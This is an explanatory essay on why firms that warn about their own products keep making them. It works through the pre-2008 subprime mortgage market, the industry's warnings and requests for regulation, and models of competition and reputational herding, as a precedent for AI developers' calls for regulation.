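# Why firms that warn about a technology's dangers often keep building it: the 2008 mortgage precedent and AI developers' calls for regulation

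## What were subprime mortgages, and who profited from them before 2008?

Firms sometimes warn that their own product is dangerous and keep making it. In the years before the 2008 crash, several American financial firms cautioned against risky mortgage lending, or asked regulators to restrain it, but stayed in the business. In 2026 the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are asking governments to slow them down while they continue to build AI systems.

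To judge such a warning, an outsider needs to know who earns money from the product and who bears the losses when it fails. Both are well documented for mortgages.

### The loans

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with weak credit, at a higher interest rate and with a higher risk of default. In *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, list the signs of weak credit that American bank regulators used, such as two payments at least 30 days late in the past year, a bankruptcy in the past five years, or a score of 660 or less on the FICO scale, which runs from 300 to 850. They also followed one pool of 3,949 subprime loans from the lender to the investors. Fewer than half of the loans paid for a home purchase. In the rest, the borrower replaced an existing mortgage with a larger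 one and took the difference in cash.

Most subprime loans had an adjustable rate. The most common type, the "2/28", had a fixed starting rate for two years and then, for the remaining 28, a rate equal to a market index plus a fixed margin. The end of the starting rate is called the reset. The starting rate was low only compared with the later rate, averaging 8.64% on the plain 2/28 loans in the pool.

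The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Subprime Mortgage Lending*, which took effect in July 2007, contains a worked example. A borrower who earns $42,000 a year takes out a $200,000 2/28 loan at a starting rate of 7%. For a balance B, a monthly interest rate r and n payments still to come, the monthly payment is

B × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

which comes to $1,331 at the start, with 360 payments ahead. Property tax and insurance add $200, so the borrower pays $1,531 a month, or 44% of income before tax. After two years the debt is still about $195,800. The index stands at 5.5% and the margin is 6%, so the new rate is 11.5%, and with 336 payments left the formula gives $1,956. With tax and insurance the monthly bill is now $2,156, which is 41% more than before and takes 62% of the borrower's income. Market interest rates have not moved at all in this example. The jump was in the contract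 from the first day.

Many contracts had caps that spread the increase over several steps. On the average 2/28 loan in the New York economists' pool, with the index unchanged, the payment rose by 14% in the 25th month and stood 26% above its starting level by the 31st. Few households on tight budgets could afford even that, and Ashcraft and Schuermann conclude that lenders probably expected the borrower to refinance before the reset. That plan depended on rising house prices, which gave the borrower equity to offer a new lender. Once prices fell, many borrowers owed nearly as much as the house was worth, or more, and could not get another loan.

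An option ARM (adjustable-rate mortgage) let the borrower choose each month between a full payment, an interest-only payment, and a minimum payment that could be less than the interest due. The lender added the unpaid interest to the debt. *Important Facts About Interest-Only and Payment Option Mortgages* (2007), federal regulators' model leaflet for borrowers, gives figures for a $200,000 loan. Someone who made only the minimum payments would pay between $739 and $987 a month for five years, compared with $1,331 on an ordinary fixed-rate loan, and would then owe $221,486. In the sixth year the payment would rise to $1,565, even if interest rates had stayed the same.

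Most option ARMs were not subprime loans, although popular accounts often confuse the two. In 2006 they made up 42% of the loans in pools of "Alt-A" mortgages and almost none of those in subprime pools. Alt-A loans went to people with good credit who often gave no proof of income.

Leveraged loans are another distinct product. They go to companies that already carry heavy debt, often to finance their takeover, so the borrower is a business with its own bankers and lawyers, and no family loses its home if the loan fails. In July 2007, Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, made the best-known banker's remark of the period, about having to dance for as long as the music plays. He was talking about leveraged loans, and Citigroup's request that regulators restrain the banks was also about those loans.

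### One loan, from broker to investor

Securitisation means pooling loans and selling investors the right to the repayments, which moves the risk away from the lender. Ashcraft and Schuermann studied a pool of loans made in the spring of 2006 by New Century Financial, a California company that was the country's second-largest subprime lender. The loans averaged about $223,000.

A subprime loan usually began with an independent mortgage broker, who found the borrower and prepared the application. *The Role of Mortgage Brokers in the Subprime Crisis* (Berndt, Hollifield and Sandås, 2010) reports that brokers accounted for about 65% of subprime loans in 2005. The broker charged the borrower a fee and also collected a "yield spread premium" from the lender, which rose with the loan's interest rate. Using records from the lender New Century, Berndt and colleagues calculated that brokers received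 an average of $5,300 per loan, and estimated that about $1,100 of this was profit. Brokers were paid when the loan closed and lost nothing if the borrower later defaulted. They earned more on the loans that later proved riskier. Many borrowers wrongly believed that the broker was working for them, according to *Credit Expansion*, a chapter in the final report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash.

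New Century funded the loan mostly with short-term borrowing from a "warehouse" lender, which might advance $9 million against $10 million of mortgages. New Century then sold the loans at a premium. A lender that sold $100 million of mortgages for $102 million made $2 million at once and passed the risk of default to the buyer.

New Century still bore some risk, however, including all the risk on loans it had not yet sold. It also made 26 promises about the loans in this pool, including that none was already in arrears, and a lender that broke such a promise generally had to buy the loan back. Early in 2007, when many new borrowers were missing their first payments, the warehouse lenders asked New Century for more collateral than it could find. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 April, which left its promises to buy back bad loans worth very little.

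A subsidiary of the investment bank Goldman Sachs bought the pool, which held $881 million of loans, and sold the loans to a trust, a legal shell that raised the money by issuing bonds. When the bonds sold, an investment bank in this position earned fees plus any premium that investors paid over the bonds' face value. It could lose money on loans it had not yet sold and on any bonds it kept.

The investors, who included pension funds, banks and insurers around the world, received interest over the life of the loans and bore the loss if borrowers defaulted. The bonds came in layers, called tranches, and the lowest tranche took the first losses in return for a higher interest rate. By August 2007, 23% of the New Century pool was projected to default, and investors were projected to lose 8.6% of the money lent, or about twice that if borrowers could no longer refinance.

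Several other firms drew an income from the same loan:

- The servicer, Ocwen, collected the monthly payments for half a percent of the outstanding debt each year, about $4.4 million at the start. It had to advance missed payments for a time, but could recover them later.
- The rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's graded the bonds. The investment bank paid them, not the investors who relied on the grades. Moody's made 44% of its 2006 revenue from grading securities of this general type, and what it risked on a bad grade was chiefly its reputation.
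- Mortgage insurers collected a premium and, if the borrower defaulted, covered part of the loss. Bad lending therefore cost them money directly, which gave them a reason to complain about it that brokers lacked. None of the loans in the New Century pool had such insurance, and borrowers elsewhere often avoided it by taking a second, "piggyback" loan in place of a down payment.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large mortgage companies that Congress had created, were mostly outside this chain. They mainly bought mortgages that met their standards, chiefly from borrowers with good credit, and guaranteed the resulting bonds, which left them with the default risk. But they also bought subprime bonds as investors. At a Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission hearing in April 2010, Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve until 2006, and Phil Angelides, who chaired the Commission, disagreed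 about how much this mattered (*Official Transcript Commission Hearing*, 2010). Greenspan estimated that the two companies had taken 40% of the subprime bonds that investors bought and kept in 2003 and 2004. Angelides answered that their share was 13% in 2005 and negligible in 2006. If both are right, Fannie and Freddie helped the market grow but were not the main buyers of its worst loans.

Some firms, including the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the mortgage lender Countrywide, worked at several points in the chain, making loans, packaging them and selling the bonds. Citigroup and other banks kept large holdings of mortgage securities, so banks still bore a good part of the loss that securitisation had moved off lenders' books.

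### Who could have set limits

Authority over this business was in many hands.

| Agency | Reach before the crash |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Bank holding companies and some state banks; rules on abusive mortgages for all lenders |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | National banks |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | Savings institutions |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Other state banks |
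| National Credit Union Administration | Credit unions |
| Federal Trade Commission | Action against deceptive practices by lenders that were not banks |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Investment banks; disclosure to buyers of bonds |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development | Housing goals for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose finances had a separate supervisor |
| State governments | Licences for brokers and independent lenders |

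New Century had no federal bank supervisor. A Federal Reserve list of lenders for 2006 places it under the housing department, to which it reported its lending data. It reported 171,241 loans that year, of which 153,390 carried a higher price than ordinary mortgages.

One federal power did reach every lender. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 (HOEPA) allowed the Federal Reserve to ban unfair or deceptive practices in mortgage lending generally. The act amended the older law on disclosure to borrowers to deal with abuses such as debts that grew over time and large final payments (Karstens, 2020, *A Primer on the 1994 Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act*). It also put strict conditions on a narrow class of very expensive loans.

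The Federal Reserve used the narrow part first. In 2001 it lowered the thresholds of interest and fees above which a loan counted as very expensive. Edward Gramlich, the governor in charge of consumer affairs, said coverage would rise from 9% of subprime loans to 26%, while an academic researcher thought it could reach 42%, according to National Mortgage News' *Gramlich Explains Fed HOEPA Move*. Angelides cited a forecast of 38% at the 2010 hearing. But when the Federal Reserve checked in 2006, the rules covered only about 1% of the market, because lenders had changed their loan terms to stay below the thresholds.

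Otherwise, the Federal Reserve relied on guidance, issued with the other bank regulators in 1999 and several times afterwards. The *Interagency Guidance on Nontraditional-Mortgage-Product Risks*, from October 2006, told banks to check that a borrower could repay an option ARM at the full rate, and a 2007 statement extended this to 2/28 loans. But guidance was not binding like a rule, and it did not apply to independent lenders such as New Century.

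Greenspan told the Commission that, because of federal supervision, banks and their affiliates had made fewer of the most controversial loans than outside lenders had. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because HSBC, Citigroup and Wells Fargo were all among the ten largest subprime lenders of 2006, and banks generally made such loans through nonbank subsidiaries. Since 1998 the Federal Reserve had had a policy of not routinely examining those subsidiaries for compliance with consumer law. Greenspan also argued that the Federal Reserve could write rules but lacked the means to enforce them. Angelides replied that the Federal Trade Commission could have enforced a broader rule. When pressed on whether this was one of his mistakes, Greenspan conceded that part of it was.

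The Federal Reserve finally used the broad power in July 2008, when it required lenders to verify that borrowers could afford higher-priced mortgages. The rule took effect in October 2009, long after subprime lending had stopped.

### Growth and collapse

Subprime lending grew from $190 billion in 2001 to $625 billion in 2005 and was still $600 billion in 2006, according to figures used by Ashcraft and Schuermann. Over the same years, the volume of new subprime bonds rose from 46% to 75% of new subprime lending. According to Greenspan, subprime loans made up a fifth of all new mortgages in 2005 and 2006, almost three times their share in 2002.

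| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2004 | The Federal Reserve begins two years of increases in short-term interest rates |
| 2005 | Subprime lending peaks |
| April 2006 | American house prices reach their high point |
| October 2006 | Bank regulators issue guidance on option ARMs and interest-only loans |
| April 2007 | New Century files for bankruptcy |
| June 2007 | Bank regulators publish their statement on subprime lending |
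| July 2007 | Rating agencies downgrade bonds from almost half of the previous year's deals in subprime and similar loans |
| March 2008 | JPMorgan Chase agrees to buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns, with help from the Federal Reserve |
| September 2008 | The government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac; Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy; the Federal Reserve rescues the insurer AIG |

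Subprime bonds outstanding in early 2007 totaled just over $900 billion. The damage was many times greater, because banks had borrowed heavily to hold these and similar assets, and lenders who could not tell which banks were safe stopped lending to most of them. Angelides told the hearing that by April 2010 more than two million families had lost their homes, another two million homes were in foreclosure, and households had lost almost $7 trillion in property value. The American Library Association's summary of *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*, the Commission's final report of 2011, lists 26 million people out of work or without enough of it, four million foreclosures and $11 trillion in lost personal wealth.

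The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that "a crisis of this magnitude need not have occurred" and that bankers and officials had ignored the warnings. Only six of its ten members signed that conclusion. Three others put more weight on a worldwide glut of credit, and the tenth, Peter Wallison, blamed the government's policy of expanding home ownership.

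## Which financial firms warned of the danger or asked for rules before the crash?

Some of the unheeded warnings came from the financial industry. A chief executive gave one at a private dinner, a trade association wrote to regulators, and several managers wrote only to their colleagues. The warnings concerned different products, and the most famous was not about mortgages.

### Charles Prince's request

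Charles Prince ran Citigroup from October 2003 to November 2007. On 26 June 2007 he attended a dinner for the heads of Wall Street's large firms at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, who was also there, described the conversation in his memoir, *On the Brink* (2010). He wrote that Prince asked whether competitive pressure gave regulators a role in restraining some of the riskier practices. Paulson summed up the question as a plea to "order us not to take all these risks".

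Thirteen days later the Financial Times published an interview Prince gave in Japan. Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops* reproduces the headline, "Citigroup chief stays bullish on buy-outs". Prince said that things would be "complicated" once the supply of easy money stopped, but that until then a bank had to "get up and dance". He denied that Citigroup, one of the biggest lenders for corporate takeovers, was pulling back, according to Time, which quoted the interview when it appeared. He also thought there was too much money available for the trouble in subprime mortgages to disrupt the takeover boom.

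Prince later gave one explanation for both remarks, when staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission questioned him on 17 March 2010 (*Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010)). He said he had been talking about loans to private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money. These firms had pushed the banks into terms that were very good for the borrower and poor for the lender. Prince believed that no large bank could stop making such loans by itself. The banks could not agree to stop together either, because "smart lawyers" would have told them that they would go to jail for it. He had therefore suggested at the dinner that the regulators "ought to consider directing us to tighten up".

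Prince's request was narrower than is often assumed. He made it in private, to officials and fellow bankers, and he told the Commission's staff that his "still dancing" remark had nothing to do with mortgages. He was worried about lenders rather than borrowers. He said there was nothing illegal about the loans in question and that the question was whether they were "smart for the lender". A bank that asks regulators to stop it from making bad deals may be giving them a useful warning, but it is not warning the public about a danger to the public.

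Some people doubted that Prince had asked for regulation. At the Commission's public hearing in April 2010, he again said he had wanted regulators to curb risk-taking across the industry. Bill Thomas, the Commission's vice-chairman, compared him to a lemming that would not be the first to stop walking. A writer on the finance blog Naked Capitalism quoted a newspaper report of the exchange and wrote of the supposed request, "I'd like to see the evidence of this."

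Paulson's memoir, published two months earlier, already contained some evidence of the request, and Paulson had no obvious reason to help Prince. But both men gave their accounts almost three years after the dinner, and Prince could not remember the date. His account is also not fully independent of Paulson's, because the Commission's lawyer read Paulson's passage aloud before Prince confirmed it. That passage names no product, so we have only Prince's word that the request was limited to leveraged loans. The timing supports him, though, because the newspaper interview was also about takeover loans. Prince very probably did make the request, though nobody can now recover his exact words.

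The request seems less significant when considered alongside Citigroup's other business. On 15 August 2007 Prince wrote to his directors about the credit markets that "whatever you have read, the reality is probably worse". He named two problems, leveraged lending and subprime, and said the bank was less exposed to subprime. He wrote that Citigroup's American consumer business had deliberately not made the "aggressive" subprime loans, though it had bought some, and that the investment bank had packaged other lenders' loans into bonds.

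This description was too favorable to Citigroup, one of the ten largest subprime lenders of 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In*, a chapter of its final report, gives figures from Clayton Holdings, a firm that checked samples of mortgages for the banks buying them. Between January 2006 and June 2007, Clayton rejected 42% of the loans it reviewed for Citigroup, the highest share among the nine banks listed, and Citigroup accepted almost a third of those rejects anyway. A high rejection rate can mean that a bank set strict tests, so the 42% is weaker evidence than it seems. Citigroup's acceptance of rejected loans is stronger evidence, although some other banks accepted a larger share of their rejects.

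Citigroup also held $43 billion of repackaged mortgage bonds that Prince said he did not know about until September 2007, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. The next month the bank estimated that it would lose between $8 billion and $11 billion on them in a single quarter. Prince is the banker best known for asking to be restrained, but his request did not cover these bonds, which caused the bank's worst losses that autumn. At the April 2010 hearing he apologised that his management team "could not see the unprecedented market collapse that lay before us" (the Los Angeles Times' *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for crisis and bailout*).

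### The mortgage insurers

The companies that insured mortgages made a much clearer request about them. In December 2005 the federal bank regulators published draft guidance on option ARMs and interest-only loans and invited comments. The insurers' trade association, the Mortgage Insurance Companies of America (MICA), replied on 29 March 2006 that it strongly endorsed the draft and wanted it to go further (Hutchinson, 2006).

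Hutchinson mainly criticized the "piggyback" loan. Suppose a family with $12,500 in savings wants a $250,000 house. A single mortgage of $237,500 would have a loan-to-value ratio (the debt divided by the price of the house) of 95%. Under the laws that created Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies could buy a mortgage with a ratio above 80% only if it carried insurance or a similar protection. So a lender might make a first loan of $200,000, which is exactly 80%, and a second of $37,500 on the same day. The family would owe the same amount, but neither loan would need insurance. Hutchinson argued that lenders often built loans this way solely to evade the legal requirement.

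MICA backed this up with an analysis of 456,114 second loans that lenders had sold to investors. Holding credit score, loan length and loan age equal, it compared loans according to the combined debt on the house:

| Combined debt as a share of the house's value | Performance compared with loans at 80% or less |
|---|---|
| 81% to 90% | 27% worse |
| Above 95% | More than 200% worse |

When a borrower defaulted, the lender's loss was also more than twice as large at a combined ratio of 90% as at 80%, and more than three times as large at 100% or above. The insurers did this analysis themselves and had a stake in the result. But the rating agency Standard & Poor's reached a similar view from its own research, and in June 2006 it decided to treat mortgages with piggyback loans as riskier than it had before.

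Hutchinson made several requests:

- The regulators should adopt the guidance quickly and state what penalties a bank would face for ignoring it. Lenders might otherwise take "guidance" to mean that compliance was voluntary.
- Piggyback loans should count as risky in their own right, even when neither loan was an option ARM or an interest-only loan.
- Banks should calculate the loan-to-value ratio of an option ARM from the largest debt the borrower could build up. For the $200,000 loan in the regulators' leaflet, which could grow to $221,486, the ratio on a $250,000 house would be 89% instead of 80%.
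- Banks that bought mortgage insurance should be able to hold less capital against their risky loans.

The last item would have brought the insurers business directly, and the second would have discouraged their main competitor. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Private MIs Win a Small Victory over Piggybacks In Fed Guidance* (2006) describes a years-long struggle against piggyback loans. The insurers' commercial interest happened to favor caution, but that does not make their warning false.

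Hutchinson also explained why she wanted official action rather than more promises from the industry. She commended the Mortgage Bankers Association and the National Association of Realtors for publishing material on the risks of these loans. But she said such statements were voluntary, would not reach many borrowers, and did nothing about the capital and reserves that banks held against losses.

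By summer the insurers were impatient. On 10 July Hutchinson wrote again, this time to the heads of the bank regulators, including Ben Bernanke at the Federal Reserve and Sheila Bair at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. She reported that interest-only loans and option ARMs made up 26% of new mortgages, up sharply from the year before. In 2005, 43% of first-time buyers had made no down payment. Hutchinson had expected lenders to slow down once they saw the draft guidance. Because they had not, and because they had changed too little after the 2005 guidance on home-equity loans, she thought the final version needed clear penalties. National Mortgage News reported her complaint that lenders were not taking the new guidance seriously.

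*Mortgage Insurance Companies letter to FDIC* (Calculated Risk, 2006), a post on a widely read housing blog, printed the July letter in full under the word "Help!" The blogger reasonably asked why the insurers did not simply charge more for riskier mortgages. They could raise premiums only on loans they insured, which would have made uninsured piggyback loans more attractive. The insurers would then have lost more of the market to the very loans they were complaining about.

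In September, William Simpson, the chairman of Republic Mortgage Insurance Company and a vice-president of MICA, testified for the association before two Senate subcommittees. He said the insurers supported the pending guidance (Simpson (2006)). The final version, released in October, discouraged the careless use of piggyback loans alongside option ARMs and interest-only loans. Inside Mortgage Finance called this a small victory for the insurers.

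Two of the association's members, MGIC and Radian, also owned about 46% each of C-BASS (Credit-Based Asset Servicing and Securitization), which used borrowed money to buy subprime loans and some of the riskiest layers of mortgage bonds. They therefore had money in subprime lending throughout the months when their trade association was urging regulators to restrain risky loans. At the end of July 2007, after C-BASS's lenders had demanded more collateral, MGIC and Radian told their shareholders that the two C-BASS stakes, together worth about $1 billion, might become worthless.

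MICA's letters were mainly about piggyback loans, option ARMs and interest-only loans, not subprime lending as such, and the association spoke for several companies, not only MGIC and Radian. Calling this hypocrisy would therefore be too simple. But MGIC and Radian knew more than most investors about how badly loans with little or no down payment could perform, and they kept their shares in C-BASS until they had lost their investment.

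### What the lenders asked for

The firms that made the loans also wanted rules, but of a different kind. States had been writing their own restrictions since 1999, when North Carolina passed a law against abusive lending, and some were much stricter than federal law. Georgia's 2002 law was the strictest, and in some cases made investors who bought a loan liable for the lender's abuses. In January 2003 Standard & Poor's announced that it would stop rating bonds that contained many of the affected loans. Lenders could not easily sell mortgages without those ratings, and Georgia weakened the law within weeks.

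Lenders then turned to Congress. Robert Ney, a Republican from Ohio, introduced a Responsible Lending Act in the House of Representatives in 2003, and he and Paul Kanjorski, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, sponsored a new version in 2005. The bills would have added some protections for borrowers nationwide, but they would also have overridden state laws on the same subject, including stricter ones. The Coalition for Fair and Affordable Lending, a lobbying group for subprime lenders, supported this approach. Consumer groups preferred a rival bill modelled on North Carolina's law, which would have left states free to add stronger protections. Congress passed none of these bills.

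The case for a single standard was reasonable. A lender that worked in fifty states had to follow fifty sets of rules, and borrowers bore part of the cost. A federal law would also have covered independent lenders such as New Century, which the bank regulators' guidance did not. But a lender that supports a national rule in place of a stricter state one is asking for less regulation in that state. On paper, these bills are the closest mortgage lenders came to asking Congress to regulate them, yet their most important effect would have been to take powers away from the states that were already regulating lenders.

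The lenders' replies to the regulators' December 2005 draft are better evidence of the lenders' attitude, because the draft proposed specific limits on specific loans. Several trade associations commented in the spring of 2006, including the Mortgage Bankers Association and the Consumer Bankers Association. The Consumer Mortgage Coalition (2006), which represented national mortgage lenders and servicers, wrote on 27 March, two days before the insurers. The Clearing House, an association of major commercial banks that included Citigroup's main bank, Citibank, sent in its members' "common concerns and suggestions".

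When the regulators published the final guidance in October 2006, they summarised the comments on the draft. Many lenders and trade groups had called it too prescriptive. Some said that banks had offered such loans successfully for years, and that the guidance would hold back new products and deny credit to people who could afford it. Others feared that banks would lose business to lenders that the federal regulators did not supervise. Fewer commenters thought the draft too weak.

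The complaint about unequal treatment resembles the one Prince made a year later, since in both cases a bank feared losing business if it held back while others did not. But Prince wanted the authorities to restrain everybody, whereas many of the lenders who wrote in 2006 wanted looser restraints on banks. An objection to uneven rules can lead to either request, so it matters which one a firm makes.

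### Warnings inside the firms

The strongest language of the period appears in executives' private messages. Angelo Mozilo co-founded and ran Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender. When the Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of fraud in June 2009, it quoted his emails at length. In April 2006 he had told colleagues that in all his years in the business he had never seen a more "toxic" product than Countrywide's subprime piggyback loans, which let people with poor credit buy a house with no money down. That September he wrote that Countrywide was "flying blind" on how its option ARMs would perform if house prices fell and unemployment rose.

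Mozilo demanded that staff stop making exceptions to the lending standards for the piggyback loans. He also suggested that Countrywide sell its newly made option ARMs instead of keeping them, which would have protected Countrywide but not the borrowers or the investors who bought the loans. Countrywide went on making both kinds of loan. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that other Countrywide executives had recognised as early as September 2004 that many of the firm's loans could have "catastrophic consequences".

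Mozilo also pressed others to take more risk. The New York Times (2008) reported that he met with Daniel Mudd, who became head of Fannie Mae at the end of 2004, and threatened to end the two companies' long partnership unless Fannie Mae began buying Countrywide's riskier loans. In October 2010 Mozilo settled the fraud case for $67.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. The central charge was that he had assured investors of the quality of Countrywide's lending while telling colleagues something very different.

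In March 2005 Kerry Killinger, the chief executive of Washington Mutual, wrote to his chief risk officer, James Vanasek, that he had never seen such a high-risk housing market, and that the general confidence in rising prices "typically signifies a bubble". Vanasek agreed. Yet two months earlier the directors had approved what the bank called a Higher Risk Lending Strategy.

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that higher-risk loans grew from 19% of Washington Mutual's new lending in 2003 to 55% in 2006, while the bank continued to present itself as a prudent lender. Killinger told the subcommittee in 2010 that he had also warned publicly about house prices from 2005 onwards and had begun to change the bank's course. Given the lending figures, any change seems to have come late. In September 2008 the government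 seized the bank and sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion.

Unlike Mozilo and Killinger, who ran their companies, David Andrukonis could not act on his own fears. In 2004, as chief risk officer of Freddie Mac, he urged his new chief executive, Richard Syron, to stop buying mortgages made to borrowers who had given no proof of income or assets. Freddie Mac kept buying them and later dismissed him. The Washington Times (2008) reported that when a House committee asked about the dismissal, Syron said the company had let Andrukonis go "for a variety of reasons". Elijah Cummings, a Democratic congressman, speculated that the reason was profit. When another member asked Syron whether he regretted the dismissal and the loans, he said "we thought we made the right decision at the time".

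The documents from that hearing show that Freddie Mac's management was warned and still bought the loans. They do not establish why Andrukonis lost his job. Syron had some reason to answer vaguely, since taxpayers were by then paying for the company's losses.

Citigroup had a similar case. Richard Bowen supervised the staff who checked mortgages that the bank bought from other lenders. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a more senior risk officer had changed large numbers of his team's decisions from "turn down" to "approved", and that many of the sampled files lacked critical documents. Bowen tried to restrain the purchases by repeatedly raising the matter with his supervisor and with company executives. Prince had asked the country's top financial officials to restrain banks' takeover lending, but when the Commission's staff asked him in March 2010 whether he knew of Bowen,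 he replied that the name "doesn't ring a bell".

These messages differ from calls for regulation, in which a firm asks government to limit the whole industry, itself included. Andrukonis was asking one company to change its conduct whatever its rivals did, and Killinger asked for nothing in his email. Regulators could not act on messages that had not reached them. An internal warning is good evidence of what its writer believed, because he had little reason to pretend to colleagues. But it puts no pressure on competitors, and if the firm is reassuring investors at the same time, the warning may become evidence of fraud.

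### How far the record supports the claim

| Who | When | To whom | Product | Request | What the firm went on doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Prince, Citigroup | June 2007 | Treasury and regulators, in private | Leveraged loans | An official instruction to banks to tighten their terms | Lending for takeovers |
| Mortgage insurers' association | March to September 2006 | Regulators and the Senate, in public | Piggyback loans, option ARMs, interest-only loans | Quick, enforced guidance, and lower capital for insured loans | MGIC and Radian kept their stakes in C-BASS |
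| Subprime lenders' lobby | 2003 and 2005 | Congress, in public | Subprime and other high-cost mortgages | One national law in place of state laws | Subprime lending |
| Many lenders and their associations | Spring 2006 | Regulators, in public | Option ARMs, interest-only loans | More flexible guidance | Offering the loans |
| Angelo Mozilo, Countrywide | 2006 | Colleagues, in private | Subprime piggyback loans, option ARMs | No exceptions to lending standards; sale of option ARMs | Making both kinds of loan |
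| Kerry Killinger, Washington Mutual | March 2005 | Chief risk officer, in private | Housing in general | None in the email | Increasing higher-risk lending |
| David Andrukonis, Freddie Mac | 2004 | Chief executive, in private | Loans without proof of income or assets | An end to the purchases | Buying the loans |
| Richard Bowen, Citigroup | 2006 and 2007 | Managers and executives, in private | Mortgages bought from other lenders | Attention to defective loans | Buying and reselling mortgages |

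Before the crash, one bank's chief executive asked once, in private, for regulation of loans to companies. That is much narrower than the claim people sometimes make, that the banks asked to be regulated. The request came so late that even a prompt response would have made little difference to the takeover loans already on the banks' books. It also would not have affected subprime mortgages, whose biggest lenders were by then failing.

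The only sustained public campaign for tighter mortgage rules came from insurers rather than banks. They named the products, supplied figures and asked early enough for new rules to have made a difference. They were also asking regulators to discourage a product that was taking their customers.

Before the crash, the mortgage lenders themselves mainly asked in public for weaker rules, through looser guidance and a national law that would override stricter state laws. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the financial sector reported spending $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008, and it blamed the industry for helping to weaken the rules. That total covers every kind of financial business and request, so it does not show what any one firm wanted. But banks had plenty of ways to ask publicly for stricter mortgage rules, and none of the large lenders described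 here publicly asked for tighter limits on its own subprime loans.

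## Why did firms keep selling what they thought was dangerous?

Charles Prince thought banks were making takeover loans on poor terms, and Angelo Mozilo called one of Countrywide's own mortgages toxic, but both companies went on lending. Economists have proposed several explanations for why a firm might do this. Some are consistent with the executives meaning what they said, while others work only if the executives did not really expect a disaster.

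### Competition

Suppose two banks sell the same kind of risky loan. Each can hold back by insisting on safer terms, or race by lending to anyone the other would accept. The table shows one bank's profit, in invented units, after losses on bad loans.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Bank holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Bank races | 4 | 1 |
| Bank races and pays a fine of 2 | 2 | −1 |

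Without a fine, the banks face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

A fine of 2 reverses the choice. If the rival holds back, racing now brings 2 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing brings −1 instead of the 0 from holding back. Both banks therefore hold back, each earns 3, and neither pays the fine. (Any fine above 1 would work, since racing adds only 1.) The rule raises each bank's profit from 1 to 3, so a bank can sincerely ask for it. Until the rule exists, the bank still earns more by racing, because stopping alone would cut its profit from 1 to 0 and raise its rival's to 4.

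The rule can leave the two banks worse off if a third lender is exempt from the fine and big enough to take whatever business they turn away. When the third lender races, each regulated bank gets 0 by holding back and would get −1 by racing, so both obey the rule. Without the rule, all three lenders would race and each would get about 1, so the regulated banks would prefer no rule to one that covers only them. If the third lender is small enough to leave each of them with more than 1, the rule is still worth having. Many lenders objected to the 2006 guidance because it did not apply to independent competitors such as New Century.

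The game leaves out a good deal, including repeated competition. Banks that compete every year can punish a rival that abandons restraint, so a few large firms might hold back without any law. That is harder when new lenders can enter the market cheaply, as they could in subprime mortgages. The table also counts only the banks' profits. Joint restraint may be more profitable because the loans are safer or because borrowers can't get better terms elsewhere, and the public should care which it is.

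Takeover lending fits the game well, since private equity firms could take their business to another bank. Mortgage insurers fit it too, since they could not raise their prices without losing customers to piggyback loans. Competition is a weaker explanation for the $43 billion of mortgage bonds that Citigroup kept, because selling bonds, unlike refusing to lend, need not drive customers to rival banks.

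### Staff and investors

A bank that sits out a boom can lose employees as well as customers. Prince feared that his bankers would leave if Citigroup alone stopped lending for takeovers. Their loss would outlast the boom, because the bank would have to rebuild the business without them.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) suggests that some chief executives may also have expanded their subprime business because they feared how the stock market would react if their banks did not grow, even where restraint would have benefited shareholders in the long run. The paper does not test this explanation.

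Managers also face a subtler pressure when investors compare them with their peers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy each other's investments and ignore what they privately know. The model assumes, as Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in *Reputational Herding*, that able managers each see part of the same truth, while poor managers see only noise. Able managers therefore tend to agree, so a manager who agrees with the others looks able and shares the blame if they all turn out to be wrong.

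An example with invented numbers gives an idea of how strong this pressure can be. Take two bankers, each as likely to be able as not. Able bankers all reach the same opinion about whether a boom will last, and that opinion is right 80% of the time. The others might as well toss a coin. One banker has joined the boom. Investors watch what the other does, wait to see how the boom ends, and then work out the chance that he is able:

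| What the other banker did | The boom lasts | The boom ends in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Joined in | 65% | 46% |
| Stayed out | 13% | 53% |

The 46%, for instance, is 7.5 divided by 16.25. Both bankers misjudge the boom in 16.25% of cases, and in 7.5% of all cases they both misjudge it and the second banker is able.

If the banker is wrong along with the others, investors' estimate of him falls only slightly from the initial 50%, but being wrong alone ruins his reputation. He also gets less credit for being right alone than for being right with the others. If he cares only about his reputation, he should therefore stay out only when he is at least 88% sure that a crash is coming. Below that threshold, he will join in even if he thinks a crash is more likely than not.

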